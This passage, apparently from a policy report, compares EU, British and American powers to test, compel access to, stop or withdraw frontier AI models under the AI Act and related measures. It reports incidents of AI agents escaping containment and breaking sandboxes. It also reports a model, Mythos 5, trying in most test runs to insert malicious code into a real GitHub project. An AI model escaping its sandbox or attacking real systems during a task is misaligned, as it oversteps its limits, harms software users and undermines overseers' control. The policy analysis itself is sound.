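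The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

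People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that formal EU proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could begin in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They said that the EU AI Act exempts research, but that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and a company appeals against the result, judges may have to decide how far the Act reaches.

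*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the legal text is mostly sufficient and that the EU's main weakness is enforcement. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test a model's hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. ENISA spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in its programme, which CEPS considers an undignified way to learn about a threat to Europe's infrastructure. CEPS is right that the AI Office would need testers however the courts read the Act. But it published the paper in June, before anyone had tried to apply the Act to a test that went wrong, and on that point the text looks less clear than CEPS suggests.

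### What each government can use as leverage

The leading developers are based in the United States, where the government can threaten their managers with criminal penalties. In the spring it opposed giving Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to Schaefer. In June it sent a letter that cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide, including in Europe. The European Commission replied that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*), but it could do little more. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned afterwards that the export order had become "a standing policy tool", TechCentral reports.

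The EU has leverage over developers because they want European customers. It can fine a developer or restrict its sales, but before August 2026 it could do neither under these rules. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after those powers took effect. The powers may have helped, but the easing of the American restrictions explains the timing at least as well. ENISA also got its access through a programme for defenders, on terms it had negotiated, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 would give the AI Office access as a supervisor. Using the EU's leverage is also politically risky, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case could bring retaliation.

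Britain has neither the developers nor a comparable market, so it relies on being useful to the companies that build the models. Farrell explains that AISI can pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending. The AI Office offers its technology specialists annually renewable contracts for at most six years. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that AISI had already proved itself, whereas nobody yet knew how good the AI Office was. He thought Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and bureaucracy.

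Such a reputation can win a developer's cooperation, as AISI's work with Anthropic after the summer shows. In July, during a test, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. AISI and Anthropic published a joint review on 23 October. Mythos 5 attacked the project in 83 percent of runs when Anthropic restarted it from one point in the record, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Two weeks later the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Goodwill had not gained AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking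 behavior* (2026).

### Whether strict market rules keep models out of Europe

Companies have withheld AI products from the EU before. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's data protection authority. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a coming model that could handle images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European rules on personal data were the main obstacle in both cases. The AI Act's duties on frontier models did not yet apply, so neither case shows their effect.

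Mythos Preview is also a poor example. Anthropic kept it from the public in every country, its named partners were all American, and the White House objected to wider access. Before it had to comply with any of these duties, the company had also said that it intended to sign the Code of Practice and believed the Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability". Law's remark about bureaucracy is the only hint that European rules played a part, and he was speculating.

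Leaving the EU altogether would rarely make sense for a large developer. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $50 billion, including $10 billion from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Withdrawal would cost it more than six times as much in lost revenue every year. Launching a new model in Europe a month late would cost much less, because most European customers would keep paying for the old one in the meantime.

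A restricted release makes avoidance even easier, because the developer loses only a few European partners. If supplying one vetted company in the EU triggers all the duties, a cautious developer can avoid them by choosing partners elsewhere, and European hospitals and banks will be the last to find their own vulnerabilities. But exempting such supply would let developers use their most dangerous models in Europe for months outside the law. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating clearly which duties apply during a restricted release and making them light for defensive work, but it would still have to insist on incident reports and access for evaluators.

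### Why publication defeats later checks

This leverage depends on the developer still controlling the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, and authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. According to CEPS, anyone could still download the model's parameters, including from Hugging Face. Banning an app stops the developer from serving customers in a country, but a ban on the parameters would have to reach every copy, including those people share through other websites and file-sharing networks in countries that have no such ban.

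A developer that publishes an open-weight model with systemic risk takes on all the AI Act's duties for such models, wherever it is based. If a laboratory in Hangzhou ignored those duties and published a dangerous model, the Commission could order a withdrawal, and companies in the EU would probably stop using the model openly. Attackers who had already downloaded the model would still have it. The Commission could also fine the laboratory, but it would struggle to collect the fine unless the laboratory had money or customers in Europe.

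American and British checks would do even less in this case. CAISI and AISI examine closed models before release with the developers' agreement, which a Chinese company has not given. American export controls apply to what leaves the United States, so they would not cover a model uploaded in China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants his proposed testing body to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he has not explained how it would make Chinese developers take part. Excluding a model from the American market would matter to a company that sells there but hardly at all to one that gives its model away. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, also rejects the premise of such controls, arguing that security comes from broad access and not from technical barriers.

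How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the earliest model that AISI has reported as beating its Zero Energy network. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027, in line with the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

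CEPS also cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3 percent on the Arena leaderboard. That lead is a poor measure of how the two compare in danger, because Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and a model can write pleasant answers without being able to break into a company's computer systems.

A state cannot undo a model's publication, so it can only prevent it or prepare for it. Prevention works only on developers who are under the state's authority before they publish. CEPS wants to add an obligation for platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to act on dangerous files. This would probably stop most casual users and many companies, because they download from the best-known site, but it would not stop a determined attacker, for the reasons CEPS gives about copies.

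Preparation means using the months of lag to repair the most important systems. Project Glasswing is meant to do this, but CEPS points out that its first places went to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already afford good security.

### Joint testing and mutual recognition

Cooperation would let a state learn from tests that it could not run itself. The most developed arrangement is the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested models together. A wider network of government AI institutes, which includes the EU, began in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint exercises to compare how its members test. These exercises help testers agree on methods but do not give any member access to an unreleased model.

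Mutual recognition would go further, because one government would accept another's test in place of its own. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories. The EU, Britain and the United States have no such agreement for frontier models, and the White House's reported request that developers withhold new models from AISI suggests a move away from one.

The EU could start using AISI's test results without a treaty. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them. A developer could present AISI's results as part of its evidence, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give them. Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, and its wording does not obviously exclude people from a foreign institute. But the developer would have to let AISI share its findings,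 and a developer that trusted AISI because it was not a regulator might then tell it less.

Several company heads have proposed broader arrangements. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international forum led by the United States, according to TechCentral. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Countries that use frontier models but do not build them would gain little from either plan unless they had a say in it. TechCentral makes this complaint about Hassabis's proposed body on behalf of African governments, and events in the spring of 2026 gave European governments some reason to share it.

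Until governments agree on something of this kind, each has to rely on its own powers, which in December 2026 were:

| | Access before release | Power to compel access | Power to stop a release | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers' documents; some models by agreement | Yes, though developers may dispute it for unreleased models | Interim order after an apparent breach; untested | Yes; untested, and of little use for open-weight models |
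| United Kingdom | Regular tests by agreement, with gaps | None | None | None specific to AI models |
| United States | Tests by agreement, up to 30 days before first release | None in the June order | None specific to AI models; export controls might serve | Export controls, used once, on disputed legal grounds |
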